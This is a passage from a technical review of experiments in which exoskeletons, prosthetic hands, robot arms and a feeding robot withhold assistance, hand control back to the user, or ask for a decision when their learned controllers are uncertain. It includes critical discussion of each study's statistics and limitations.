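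Pretraining on other people works well for EEG, where recordings are plentiful. When Haxel and colleagues instead trained one network from scratch on each new user, its accuracy on a flickering-light task dropped from 95% to 32%. They also found that the total number of trials mattered more than how many people the trials came from. Few trials are available for implanted electrodes, and alignment between individuals is still weak. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with monkeys, average R-squared was 0.371 between sessions of one animal and 0.218 between animals.

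Future implants will have more electrodes, but that may not slow the drift. In Wilson and colleagues' model, the average overlap between old and new tuning after a day is α for any number of channels k, while the variation around that average shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A larger array would therefore lose its calibration just as fast but more predictably, which would suit a method that makes a small correction every day. The model assumes that channels drift independently, so a shift of the whole array could still cause a sudden loss of calibration.

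## Experiments with devices that stop assisting when unsure

Refitting takes time, and some movements will be missing from any training set. A device can limit the harm by not assisting whenever a monitor indicates that the learned controller is unreliable. Researchers have tried this in closed loop with an ankle exoskeleton and with controllers for muscle-operated prostheses. Nearly all participants were able-bodied, so they lost little when the device did nothing.

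### Seven gait models on one exoskeleton

Tourk and colleagues run a monitor alongside the network that sets their exoskeleton's torque. The monitor consists of seven more networks, each trained to estimate gait phase from the last second of data on 16 sensor channels. Each network outputs the sine of the phase for each leg, which changes smoothly at heel strike. Phase drops from 100% to 0% there, so the phase estimates of two networks that placed the strike a few milliseconds apart would briefly differ by almost the full range. The uncertainty score is the ensemble variance defined earlier, averaged over the two legs. Since each output lies between −1 and 1, the variance is about 0.001 if the outputs typically differ from their mean by 0.03, and about 0.33 if they scatter evenly over the whole range.

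The software then takes the median of the scores from the last half second, so that a brief spike does not switch the boots off. This delays the response by about a quarter of a second. When this median is above a threshold, the torque drops to zero.

The threshold, the 99.5th percentile of the training scores, depends only on walking and jogging data. Another team could therefore set up the same monitor without recording squats, stumbles or other movements the controller was not built for. However, a few odd strides in the training data may determine the threshold.

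In an offline test on recordings from three new people, this ensemble reached a J of 92.3% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. Gait phase has to be measured during training and exists only for repetitive movements such as walking, so the researchers also tried monitors that do not need it, but none did as well.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error did not separate unfamiliar from familiar movement, probably because standing or sitting still is easy to reconstruct. Changing the size of the network's middle layer did not fix this. The network also reconstructed walking and jogging less well in the validation recordings, which came mostly from new people, than in the training recordings, so its error may have responded to a new person as much as to a new activity.

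The researchers then looked at the middle layer, where walking data form a ring because each stride repeats the last. They scored each new window by how isolated it was from the training data in that layer. J was 84.9% on the recordings they had used to develop the method, but only 58.5% on three people whose data they had held back. They also tried a generative adversarial network, which learned to tell real sensor data from artificial data. Its J was 63.0%, partly because it classed jogging as unfamiliar even though the training data contained plenty of it.

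### Outdoors with three new wearers

Only the gait-phase ensemble was tested in closed loop, so it is unknown whether the offline ranking of the monitors would have held. Three more people wore the exoskeleton on a circuit around a university campus. They climbed stairs and ramps, opened a bin with a foot pedal, sat on a bench, jumped off a kerb, squatted, walked and jogged, while the monitor turned the torque on and off. Three observers from outside the research team watched the video and marked the movement as familiar whenever the wearer walked or jogged for at least two steps. Their majority label served as the ground truth.

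| Test of the gait-phase ensemble | J |
|---|---|
| Offline, three people | 92.3% |
| Outdoors, all data | 74.4% |
| Outdoors, without transitions | 77.0% |
| Outdoors, without stairs | 81.0% |
| Outdoors, without either | 84.7% |
| Outdoors, within half a second of a transition | 30.1% |

The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.993 to 0.818. Its standard deviation across the three wearers was 0.20, so the average poorly predicts the result for another wearer.

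Tourk and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall. It barely changed between the tests, from 90.3% to 89.3%, but F1 depends on how common the positive class is, and the mix of activities differed. The offline figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines recall as the share of unfamiliar movement caught and states that 80.1% of the offline windows were unfamiliar. On that basis, the recall and J reported for an ensemble trained on an artificial target instead of gait phase would imply a precision of about 93%, but the paper gives 45.7%. J is the same whichever class counts as positive, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

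Stairs account for part of the drop. The monitor was right only 71.1% of the time there, because it often classified climbing as walking and left the torque on. The steps were unusually shallow, 15 centimetres high and 41 deep, so climbing them resembled walking up a ramp. On a staircase of ordinary proportions, which only the second and third wearers tried, accuracy was 88.9%. The offline results for individual activities had already shown this weakness with shallow stairs, although it was not apparent from the overall J.

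Tourk and colleagues argue that these mistakes matter less than others because torque timed for walking may still help in a similar movement. They point out that the monitor worked well when wearers hung from a railing with their feet off the ground, where torque could not have been useful. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether the torque on the stairs helped or hindered. A person with weak legs might also have less room for error on stairs than these wearers, who could jog and jump.

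Transitions were a harder problem, and the offline J could not reflect them because the offline recordings contained none. When a wearer stops walking, the one-second window still contains mostly walking data, and the median filter adds more delay. The observers' labels are also least certain during transitions, because a movement can be halfway between walking and sitting. Tourk and colleagues suggest changing the torque gradually at transitions, which would soften the effect of a late decision but not make it any earlier.

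Even without stairs and transitions, J was 7.6 percentage points lower outdoors than offline. The wearers and some of the movements were new, and the torque affected how the wearers moved. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

False alarms also became much more frequent. The monitor's threshold was set so that it would withhold assistance during 0.5% of the walking and jogging in the training data, which came from nine people on a treadmill. With three new people outdoors, its accuracy was 89.4% on level walking and 86.5% on jogging, so it wrongly withheld assistance for 11% and 13% of the time. In the earlier work mentioned above, unexpected loss of assistance on 2–5% of steps reduced trust. The outdoor rates are well above that range, although they are shares of time rather than steps.

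### Prostheses that ignore low-confidence commands

A prosthetic hand can stay still when the classifier's highest probability for a command is below a threshold, which engineers call rejection. A wrong movement is worse than no movement because the user has to undo it with the opposite contraction, which the classifier may also misclassify. If the hand stays still, the user only has to try again.

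The method dates from 2013, when Scheme and colleagues tested it with able-bodied people and amputees. Robertson, in *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error*, cites that work as showing better real-time control in both groups. The best threshold was 0.97 for the able-bodied users and 0.90 for the amputees, so a device tuned only on able-bodied people would probably have been too unresponsive for amputees. Scheme's classifier, linear discriminant analysis, also leaves little room to adjust the threshold, because its confidence tends to jump from low to high.

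In the 2019 experiment, Robertson instead used a support vector machine, whose confidence values are spread more evenly. Twenty-four able-bodied people wore eight electrodes around the forearm and steered a cursor by rotating the wrist and by opening and closing the hand. They had ten seconds to reach each target and stay on it for one second. Each person completed 48 trials without rejection, then 48 at each of seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80.

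The main measure was throughput, which credits users for both speed and accuracy. It divides the difficulty of a target by the time taken to reach it, with difficulty defined as

ID = log₂(D / W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target and W its width. A target 100 units away and 10 wide has a difficulty of 3.46 bits, so reaching it in three seconds gives a throughput of 1.15 bits per second. These bits measure aiming and are not comparable with the bits per second quoted for selecting letters or squares.

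Throughput was higher with rejection than without it at every threshold, and was highest between 0.60 and 0.75. Rejection also made the cursor's path straighter and its stops cleaner, especially at thresholds of 0.70 and above. At 0.80, however, many participants said the controller was sluggish or failed to start. Raising the threshold kept reducing wrong movements, but the number of correct commands the software discarded grew faster. The share of trials completed did not differ significantly between any two settings.

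The order of the tests weakens the comparison between trials with and without rejection. Every participant did the trials without rejection first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. This is plausible because participants with previous experience of muscle control were faster and had higher throughput than beginners. The thresholds came in random order, so the comparison between them does not have this problem.

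In Robertson's (2019) *Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*, ten able-bodied people used both types of classifier, with and without rejection, in random order. This order was better than the previous experiment's, and the results were less favourable to rejection. Rejection again made the paths cleaner, but adding it to either classifier did not reliably improve speed, throughput or the share of completed trials. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and Robertson suspects that one or both thresholds were too high. The two experiments give stronger evidence that rejection reduces errors than that it helps people finish tasks sooner.

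Rejection seems to filter out unclear contractions without changing what the user does. In *Rejection of Systemic and Operator Errors in a Real-Time Myoelectric Control Task*, Robertson, Englehart and Scheme (2018) separated the classifier's mistakes from the user's, such as tensing the opposing muscles to brake the cursor when relaxing would have stopped it. High rejection thresholds roughly halved the errors that reached the cursor, but users went on making mistakes at nearly the same rate. In a later experiment, Robertson found that rejection did not affect how well people learned to control the system.

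### What recordings and error rates predict

An earlier offline analysis of recordings gave a good estimate of where to set the threshold. It projected that the best value for a support vector machine would lie between 0.60 and 0.70, close to the range that Robertson found in live use. But offline accuracy is a poor guide to how well people will control the device. Robertson cites six studies on this point, and *A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* (2021) makes it too while looking for offline measures that predict control better.

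Robertson's results show that errors counted during live use can also mislead. The total error rate correlated at −0.87 with the efficiency of the cursor's path but at only −0.18 with throughput, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in throughput. Experienced participants made as many errors as beginners but were faster. A designer who tunes a monitor to minimise errors would therefore set a higher threshold than users want.

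A threshold also does not carry over from one classifier to another. *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* uses a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and treats the share of votes as a probability. These shares tend to avoid values near 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.7 means something different than it does for a support vector machine. The probabilities need correcting before a threshold can carry over. Even within one device, different motions may need different thresholds. *Multi-Grip Classification-Based Prosthesis Control With Two EMG-IMU Sensors* describes a hand with a separate threshold for each grip. Twelve able-bodied people and two people with below-elbow amputations used it to pick up and place objects. This tested the thresholds on a physical hand rather than just a cursor, but two amputees are too few to show what thresholds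 amputees in general would need.

Excessive rejection remains a problem with newer methods. *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions* compares three ways of rejecting commands to a prosthetic hand controlled through touch-sensitive film on the skin. One of them calculates the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when several motions are about equally likely. It gave the highest accuracy on the commands it accepted, but it rejected more than 30% of the motions that users were supposed to make. A simpler method, which checks whether several two-way classifiers agree, rejected fewer motions, and its rejections were more often correct.

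### Movements that the classifier has never seen

The experiments above mostly concern known motions that the classifier is unsure about. But a prosthesis user also tenses the forearm to lift a bag or lean on a table. If the classifier confidently mistakes such a contraction for a known motion, a confidence threshold will not stop the hand from moving.

*Big data in myoelectric control* tested rejection on gestures inside and outside the training set, with classifiers trained on many people and used by newcomers without calibration. Rejection helped with gestures in the training set, but reliably rejecting gestures outside it remained unsolved. The paper deals with single gestures that trigger a command, such as ending a phone call. A wrong decision here can be worse than a brief cursor movement because the user may not be able to undo the command.

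Autoencoders may be more useful for muscle signals than they were for the exoskeleton. In *Rejecting Novel Motions in High-Density Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Using Hybrid Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise intended motions from a dense grid of electrodes, then trained autoencoders on the network's learned features. Signals from new motions differed clearly from those of the trained motions, so the software could reject the new ones. One likely reason for the contrast with the exoskeleton is that an unfamiliar contraction produces a complicated pattern across the grid, while many of the exoskeleton's unfamiliar activities produced almost no signal. The method needs many more electrodes than the six or eight in the experiments described earlier, and it might also struggle with unfamiliar activities that produce little muscle activity.

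### Brain responses to a device's mistakes

All of these monitors are meant to detect failures from the signals that drive the device. The user is another source of information, and usually notices when the device does something wrong. The brain produces a characteristic response to a perceived mistake, called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can pick up within about half a second. In principle, this response could reveal even the uniform rotation of tuning described earlier.

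In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) tested the idea with 15 young adults who had no history of brain disorders. Each participant moved one hand, hidden from view, on a table, and a robot arm copied the movement towards a target. In 30% of trials, the robot stopped responding partway and rose by five centimetres. If the software then detected an error-related potential, the robot came back down and the participant could finish the movement.

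The detector had to work without knowing when an error might occur. During 240 calibration trials, it learned to recognise brain activity from 0.3 to 0.75 seconds after an error. In the next 120 trials, used for testing, it examined a new, overlapping stretch of the signal every 18 milliseconds and reported an error when two in a row exceeded a threshold chosen for that participant. It detected the error in 70% of error trials and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of correct trials, giving a J of 56.8%.

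Correct trials lasted only about two seconds, so a false alarm in 13.2% of them amounts to one for about every 15 seconds of correct movement. The researchers counted these alarms but did not let them affect the robot, so the participants never experienced them. In a real device, each one might interrupt a correct movement, and the interruption could itself provoke an error-related potential.

Generous scoring also raises the detection rate. The trial continued for about five seconds after the robot stopped, and a detection at any point in that time counted as a success. If false alarms were as frequent during this wait as in correct trials, more than a quarter of the error trials would have contained one by chance. The researchers allowed the longer period because a single mistake can cause more than one error-related potential, so some late detections may well have been genuine.

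Errors were also far more common in the experiment than they should be in daily use. At these detection rates, about 69% of alarms would be genuine if errors occurred in 30% of trials, but only about 22% if errors occurred in 5%. A designer could use a single alarm to slow the device or ask for confirmation, and wait for several before handing over control.

Users can respond to errors that they feel as well as errors that they see. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* describes an arm orthosis that occasionally pushed the wrong way for a quarter of a second while eight healthy students bent and straightened their arms. The students pressed a button with the other hand whenever they noticed a fault, which recorded when each of them had perceived it. A button is a simpler monitor for users who can press one, so error-related potentials would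 be most valuable to people who cannot do so quickly or at all.

In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, deliberate control errors also produced error-related potentials, which varied in size and shape between users. Some participants learned to limit the effect of the errors by tensing opposing muscles or by moving very fast through parts of the task, but their brains still responded to the errors. Tensing the arm against the device also changes the muscle signals, which could disturb a controller that depends on them.

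There is less evidence from disabled people. Lopes-Dias and colleagues cite work in which the potentials had a similar form in people with and without spinal cord injury. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* extends the testing to people with cerebral palsy, stroke and amputation. The paper also discusses using the potentials to keep a classifier up to date, since they could show which of its recent decisions were wrong. A refit would then use some information that does not come from the decoder's own output. But the laboratory errors all began suddenly, at a moment the researchers had chosen. A cursor that becomes slightly less accurate each day may never surprise its user enough to produce a clear response.

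## Experiments with robot arms that return control to the user

A prosthetic hand that ignores a doubtful command stays still until the user tries again. With a joystick-operated robot arm, the user's commands can instead take over the movement as the learned controller's share of control shrinks. This only helps if the user can finish the task with the joystick, which is harder to test than whether the arm returns control at the right moment.

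### A familiar fridge and a new drawer

In the blending rule given earlier, the arm's movement is β times the robot's action plus (1 − β) times the user's. Suppose the robot has learned to open the fridge, but the user now wants a drawer on the opposite side. The user commands 10 centimetres per second to the right, and the robot's action is 10 centimetres per second to the left. If β is 0.8, the arm moves left towards the fridge at 6 centimetres per second, even if the user keeps steering towards the drawer. At 0.5 the commands cancel and the arm stops. At 0.2 it moves right at 6 centimetres per second, and at 0 it follows the joystick exactly.

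Many shared-autonomy systems compare the user's commands with a fixed list of goals and raise β as one goal becomes more probable. If the user's goal is not on the list, the system still picks the most probable goal that is. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a participant who tried to open a drawer with such a system. Its list contained only two objects on the table, one of them a notepad next to the drawer. The arm started in roughly the right direction, then got stuck as the participant steered toward the drawer and the robot toward the notepad.

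### How SARI recognises a new task

SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) extends the robot arm of Jonnavittula and Losey described earlier, which learns tasks from past use and so needs no list of goals. It infers the current task only from the user's commands. If it also used the robot's own actions, the arm's movement toward a fridge would count as evidence that the user wanted the fridge.

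The researchers train the discriminator that sets β with examples of unfamiliar behaviour, which they create by distorting recorded paths, so nobody has to record tasks that the robot should not recognise. During use, the discriminator scores the arm's current position and the user's latest command together. The software refits SARI's networks between sessions, so the robot learns to recognise a new task as the user repeats it.

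Jonnavittula and colleagues also calculate how far from a new goal the arm could end up. In their simplest model, the user and the robot each command a speed proportional to the remaining distance, the user towards the new goal g* and the robot towards the old goal g. If β is constant, the arm stops at the position s where the commands cancel:

β(g − s) + (1 − β)(g* − s) = 0, so g* − s = β(g* − g)

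With the fridge and drawer handles 50 centimetres apart and β stuck at 0.6, the arm stops 30 centimetres short of the drawer.

A working discriminator should lower β as the user's commands depart from the old pattern. If the goals are a distance d apart, the model gives an average β of

E[β] = exp(−d² / 2S) / √(2πS), where S = σ_past² + σ_now²

Here σ_past and σ_now measure the scatter in the user's commands in earlier sessions and now. The expected error eventually stays below E[β] · (σ_past² / S) · d. When the formula for E[β] exceeds the designer's maximum for β, β equals that maximum and the constant-β result applies. The table gives the resulting error limits for a maximum β of 1 and equal scatter in both periods.

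| Distance between old and new goal | Scatter of 0.1 metres | Scatter of 0.2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm | 12 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.1 cm | 7.4 cm |

The hardest case is therefore a new goal close to an old one. When the two are 15 centimetres apart, the limit on the error equals the whole distance, so the arm could end up at the old goal. Unsteady commands, such as those from users with a tremor or spasms, make the problem worse because the tasks become harder to tell apart. However, the model does not include how users might respond when they see the arm go wrong. In simulations, the measured errors followed the formula when the goals were far apart and were smaller than the limit when the goals were close.

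### Simulated users and two groups of volunteers

The first SARI experiments paired real and simulated arms with a simulated user who gave noisy commands. After five demonstrations of opening a drawer, SARI reduced the time this user spent on the joystick. When the user reached for a cup the robot had never encountered, the effort was no greater than without assistance, and often less. The path to the cup began like the path to the drawer, so the robot could help with the first part before returning control.

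If a monitor returns control too readily, the robot makes little use of what it has learned. In another simulation, the researchers set β using DropoutDAgger, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. The arm had seen the user lift a glass five times, but small departures from those demonstrations made it return control, so it rarely helped, while SARI kept assisting.

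The discriminator also has to work as the number of tasks grows. SARI's accuracy in reaching fixed goals stayed about the same as the number of goals rose to 20. With kitchen skills such as stabbing fruit and pushing a bowl, performance got worse as the number of skills rose to eight, partly because the arm passes through similar positions in different skills. A household involves far more than eight skills. The researchers suggest separate models for cooking and dining, but the system would then have to choose the right one.

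Ten people with an average age of 22 then used a real arm. When the robot had already learned two goals, SARI saved about as much effort as the system with a list. The participants then reached for a new cup and opened a new drawer nine times each, and the software refitted its networks after every three attempts. After six repetitions, they needed the joystick significantly less for the drawer than they did without assistance. One participant said that by the end the robot kept moving in the right direction without help. When users let go of the joystick, the discriminator has less input to classify, and Jonnavittula and colleagues acknowledge that SARI does not account for users who change their behaviour in this way.

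A second group of ten participants tested the return of control more directly. They dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred with a spatula, doing the last two tasks both before and after the robot had learned them. The researchers compared SARI with direct joystick control and with CASA, a method by Zurek and colleagues that also learns from demonstrations. They capped β at 0.6 so that participants could always steer. On new tasks, CASA's average β stayed near that cap, while SARI's was significantly lower. Participants also took significantly longer on these tasks with CASA. Nine of the ten preferred SARI.

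The cap offers only limited protection. In the drawer example, a β of 0.6 would still move the arm towards the fridge at 2 centimetres per second. The researchers also treated three attempts by each of ten people as 30 independent results, which somewhat overstates the evidence. To save time, they trained both methods on expert demonstrations, so the trials with this group did not test whether the robot can learn a task from its own user's less polished attempts.

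### What the user can do with the joystick

Both groups were non-disabled people using an ordinary hand-held controller. A disabled adult who regularly operates robot arms also tried SARI over the internet, watching the arm through live video and using a wheelchair joystick to press on-screen buttons. In one hour, the participant poured and dropped things once with each of the three methods. SARI reduced the time spent giving commands and seldom worked against the participant. But the robot had already learned both tasks, so it never needed to return control.

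Someone who operates an arm every day can presumably do some tasks unaided, though perhaps slowly. Jonnavittula and colleagues cite work that describes full manual control as tedious and physically tiring, and surveys in which disabled users of robot arms preferred shared autonomy to both full manual control and full automation. SARI's β depends only on how familiar the behaviour is, so it leaves out q, the probability that the fallback fails, which the earlier handover rule added to the threshold.

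When a task really is new, leaving out q may not matter much. Suppose a handover is a tenth as bad as an error and the user fails 60% of the time with the joystick alone. The robot should then yield when its own chance of error exceeds 0.7, and its chance of error on a task it has never seen is probably higher than that. The omission matters when the discriminator mistakes a familiar task for a new one. The robot then hands over a task on which it might have had a 5% chance of error to a user who will probably fail. False alarms therefore do the most harm to the users who depend most on assistance, and tests with volunteers who can manage without it will not reveal that harm.

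In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested whether people can work against a robot that does not yield. They set up an arm in a public walkway and asked 30 passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The assistance steered towards three false goals placed around the cups. With β fixed at 0.5, participants succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts, or 35%.

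For the next four attempts, the researchers adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. The 16 people who had succeeded at most once got a β of 0.2, and then succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Their successes took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 29.9 seconds for everyone's successes in the first round. This suggests that returning most of the control to the user helps a lot, even if the robot keeps pulling the wrong way. However, the arm also moved at half speed in this condition, and the participants had already practised, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of β.

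The five best participants moved to a β of 0.8 and a faster arm, and still succeeded in half of their 20 attempts. The robot's inferred goal depended on their commands, and some participants found positions where the arm would hover almost by itself. If the robot had always pushed directly against them, as in the drawer example, success would have been impossible. Other participants began by moving the joystick to see how the arm responded. SARI's discriminator might classify such exploration as a new task, even though the user is only getting used to the assistance. Almost all the participants were students, and a joystick may allow far more of this experimenting than a sip-and-puff device.

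### When the joystick needs a translator

Direct control is harder when the joystick has fewer directions than the arm has joints. Zhao and colleagues used a network that takes the position of a two-way joystick and the current state of the arm, and outputs velocities for seven joints. The network determines how the arm responds to the joystick, so without it users typically have to switch between modes that each control part of the arm, even for simple tasks.

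The network also outputs a lower and an upper limit for each joint velocity, and adaptive conformal prediction stretches the interval between them to fit a particular user. Suppose the network predicts 0.10 for one joint, with limits of 0.08 and 0.12, but the user wanted 0.13. The limits would have to be 1.5 times as far from the prediction to include 0.13. The score for that moment is the largest such factor across the joints, and past scores determine how far to stretch the next intervals. The software flags an input when the intervals' overall width exceeds a threshold.

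The researchers tested this on recorded demonstrations. In one task, half of the 14 training demonstrations showed a cup grasped by its handle and half by its lip. In another, each of 120 demonstrations led to one of two goals. The table shows how often the interval contained the intended action. The target was 90%.

| Test demonstrations | Original limits | After conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
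| Grasping the cup by its lip | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Taking direct paths to the goals | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Taking very indirect paths to the goals | 68.8% | 90.2% |

The original limits were badly overconfident, even for a researcher who had also supplied some of the training demonstrations. The values near 90% in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the method uses labels from the recordings to keep adjusting its intervals towards 90%.

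Interval width is more informative about whether the method could serve as a monitor. The method flagged direct paths mainly at the start, when the goal was still unclear, and indirect paths throughout. In a separate test with imprecise training demonstrations, the network's average error when grasping a cup was 0.018 on flagged inputs and 0.010 on the others. When reaching for a goal, it was 0.014 on flagged inputs and 0.006 on the others. The differences were statistically significant, but Zhao and colleagues do not report recall or specificity. They also chose a separate threshold for each task.

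An ensemble of five networks was less consistent. Its intervals covered 81.7% of intended actions in a simple navigation task. With the cup, they covered every intended action but were about 17 times as wide as the conformal intervals. Intervals that wide can contain nearly any action, so the user learns little from them.

The method did worst with people who used the joystick differently. Three volunteers with technical backgrounds looked at consecutive arm positions and chose the joystick input they would have used to move the arm from one to the next. The original limits covered less than 10% of the intended actions. Conformal adjustment increased coverage but did not bring it to 90% within one path of about 35 steps. The guarantee described earlier is uninformative over so few steps because its error bound is still far above 100%.

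For one of these volunteers, the monitor flagged every input after the first. A device that returned control at each flag would stop assisting this person after the first input, and a network fitted to how they use the joystick would serve them better. The flag does not identify that remedy, because the method does not distinguish between causes of uncertainty. Asking "lip or handle?" would settle an ambiguous grasp but would not correct a misread joystick. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a flag could stop the arm, prompt a question or trigger more data collection, but they tried none of these with a live user. The experiments therefore show where the network is likely to be wrong but do not test a handover.

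### Adapting instead of yielding

Some users have no direct control to fall back on. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for a person who controls a robot arm only by looking at things. A webcam and an existing gaze-tracking network produce 128 numbers at each moment, and there is no natural way to turn these into forces at the arm's seven joints. When the system misreads the user, it changes its interpretation and keeps control.

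The system learns in two stages. A simulated arm first practises tasks without a user, such as pressing each of five light switches, and learns to represent its behaviours with three numbers. A second network then learns to convert the user's gaze into those three numbers, which is much easier than learning to control every joint. The user gives feedback only by pressing a button at the end of each attempt to indicate success or failure.

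The software can learn from every moment of a successful attempt, because once the arm has pressed the right switch, the target is known and the practised controller can compute what the arm should have done. The software also corrects any failed attempts that came before, on the assumption that the user wanted the same switch throughout. This resembles the pseudo-label methods for cursors, with the user's confirmation as an added safeguard.

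Twelve people with an average age of 21 operated the simulated arm. They first watched a few videos of it working while the webcam recorded their eyes to provide the software's initial calibration. Each person then made 50 attempts with a fixed controller and 50 with the adaptive one. Each set took about 11 minutes, and the researchers varied the order. Adaptation raised the success rate for most participants, both with switches and with bottles on a shelf, and the differences were statistically significant. The advantage appeared after about 20 attempts.

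This was partly a correction of a poor calibration. People's gaze differs between watching a video and steering, and the fixed controller had learned only from the videos. Chen and colleagues say that lighting and head position may also have changed, but they did not separate the causes. In other tests they introduced the shift deliberately, by adding a switch that was missing from the calibration data or by placing a sliding door in front of the bottle. Success rates rose with practice in both cases.

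With simulated users, the adaptive controller succeeded in 83% of attempts on the switches and 79% on the bottles, compared with 50% and 53% for the fixed one. When it did not correct earlier failures, its rates were 54% and 55%. But the software can correct failures only if the user eventually succeeds. Participants had to move on after five failed attempts at a task, which happened in 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks across all conditions. The system learned nothing from those attempts, so users with the worst control may benefit least.

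The controller's mistakes also affect the user. In the simulation, a wrong switch wastes about 13 seconds before the arm resets itself. A real arm might break something or hit the person in the wheelchair, so it would still need a monitor that can stop it. The feedback also requires a reliable button press, so someone who can move only their eyes would need another way to signal.

### Asking for a decision

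A robot can also keep control of the movement and ask the user only for a decision. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani et al., 2024) applies this to feeding people who cannot eat without help, of whom there are about a million in the United States. The robot looks at a piece of food and chooses between six ways of picking it up. If it is unsure, it can ask the user which to use. Answering requires much less physical ability than taking over the arm, so a person who cannot move a joystick accurately may still be able to do it.

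Each question still interrupts the meal, so the researchers measured the burden in an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, 89 without, and three occupational therapists who imitated the effects of a stroke. Participants answered a robot's questions while doing sums, transcribing a video or doing nothing else. Some questions were multiple choice, while others asked the participant to draw a box around the food or explain why the robot had failed. On a combined score of reported workload, the disabled participants and therapists averaged 0.40 and the others 0.36, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers used the answers to train a model that predicts workload from the type and timing of recent questions.

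The robot asks when

(r₂ + u₂) − (r₁ − u₁) > w · L

Here r₁ and r₂ are the estimated chances of success for the best and second-best actions, u₁ and u₂ are their margins of uncertainty, L is the predicted workload, and w is the weight given to workload. Suppose the best action has an estimate of 0.7 with a margin of 0.15, and the second-best has an estimate of 0.5 with a margin of 0.2. The left side is then (0.5 + 0.2) − (0.7 − 0.15) = 0.15. If w is 0.3 and the predicted workload is 0.4, the threshold is 0.12, so the robot asks. At a workload of 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.18, so the robot acts alone.

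This rule's penalty for handing over control varies with the user's recent experience, whereas the penalty in Chow's rule is fixed. It assumes that the user knows the best action, which may be optimistic when the choice is how to angle a fork into a slice of banana. In simulation, even a robot that always asked and always received the best available answer averaged a task reward of only 0.73, because the right action can still fail on slippery or fragile food.

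Nineteen people, including one with multiple sclerosis, tested the robot with banana slices, baby carrots and cantaloupe. Task success was 26% higher than with a robot that never asked for help, and the increase in workload was 47% smaller than with one that always asked. The study used a real robot and live users, but only one participant was disabled, so it provides little evidence of how the balance between task success and workload differs for the people who need such a robot.

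The simulations suggest that the selective robot's performance could depend greatly on whose data trained the workload model. With the model trained on people without mobility limitations, the robot's average task reward was 0.67, compared with 0.29 for a robot that never asked. With the model trained on the disabled participants and therapists, it asked fewer questions and its reward fell to 0.34. That is a large change for groups whose average workload differed by only 0.04, and the model is based on data from 17 people. A robot built to spare disabled users effort could therefore leave them with nearly as many failed bites as one that never asks. The setting w controls the trade-off between user effort and task success, and some users might prefer to answer more questions and drop less food.

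## Experiments on the moment of handover

A feeding robot can wait for a person's answer, but a device on a walking person's leg can't, because the next step comes about half a second later. Its designer therefore has to decide in advance how long a problem must last before the learned controller gives up control, how good conditions must be before it resumes, what the device does in between, what to tell the user, and how assistance returns.

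### When to leave and when to resume

The exoskeleton of Tourk and colleagues turns its torque off and on at a single threshold, so assistance cuts in and out if the uncertainty score hovers near that threshold. One remedy is a dwell time, the time the score must stay past the threshold before the device switches. Another is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for turning assistance off and back on. For example, if the score varies between 0.08 and 0.12, a device with a single threshold of 0.10 switches at every crossing. If the device instead turns assistance off above 0.10 and back on only below 0.06, it switches off once and stays off.

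The handover rule given earlier leads to hysteresis once resuming has a cost of its own, c_r. The device should then

leave when p > q + c_h / c_e, and resume when p < q − c_r / c_e

With c_h and c_r both 1, c_e = 10 and q = 0.3, the device hands over control when the chance of an error exceeds 0.40 and resumes when it drops below 0.20. Between these thresholds, the device stays in its current mode. With a perfect fallback (q = 0), it would never resume, so a designer also has to count the user's effort without assistance.

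Delays add up both when the controller removes its torque and when it restores it. The timeline below uses the one-second input window and quarter-second filter delay from Tourk and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions: a stride takes 1.1 seconds, the networks disagree once 0.3 seconds of their input comes from the new movement, and the score must stay low for one second before the torque returns.

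| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The wearer stops walking and starts to squat |
| 0.30 s | The raw uncertainty score crosses the threshold |
| 0.55 s | The filtered score crosses it and the torque goes to zero |
| 3.00 s | The wearer starts walking again |
| 4.00 s | The input window contains only walking, and the raw score drops |
| 4.25 s | The filtered score drops |
| 5.25 s | The dwell time ends and torque returns at 50% |
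| 6.35 s | Torque rises to 80% |
| 7.45 s | Torque reaches 100% |

The boots could deliver one unwanted push in the first 0.55 seconds. A shorter filter would reduce that risk but let through more brief false alarms. When assistance resumes, the wearer walks for nearly four and a half seconds before it reaches full strength, so someone who takes five strides across a kitchen would get full assistance for about one of them. Withdrawing assistance quickly and restoring it slowly suits only wearers who can manage without the torque.

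The monitor also has to detect good conditions while the device is off. Tourk and colleagues trained their monitor on walking with the boots both powered and unpowered. A monitor trained only on powered walking might classify unassisted walking as unfamiliar and never switch the torque back on.

How much delay is acceptable depends on what the device does next. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* describes a controller that recognised changes of terrain 300 to 1,000 milliseconds late on average. The paper treats a delay as acceptable if recognition comes before the torque for that stride begins, so whether a half-second delay is acceptable can depend on when in the stride it occurs.

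### Taking assistance away on purpose

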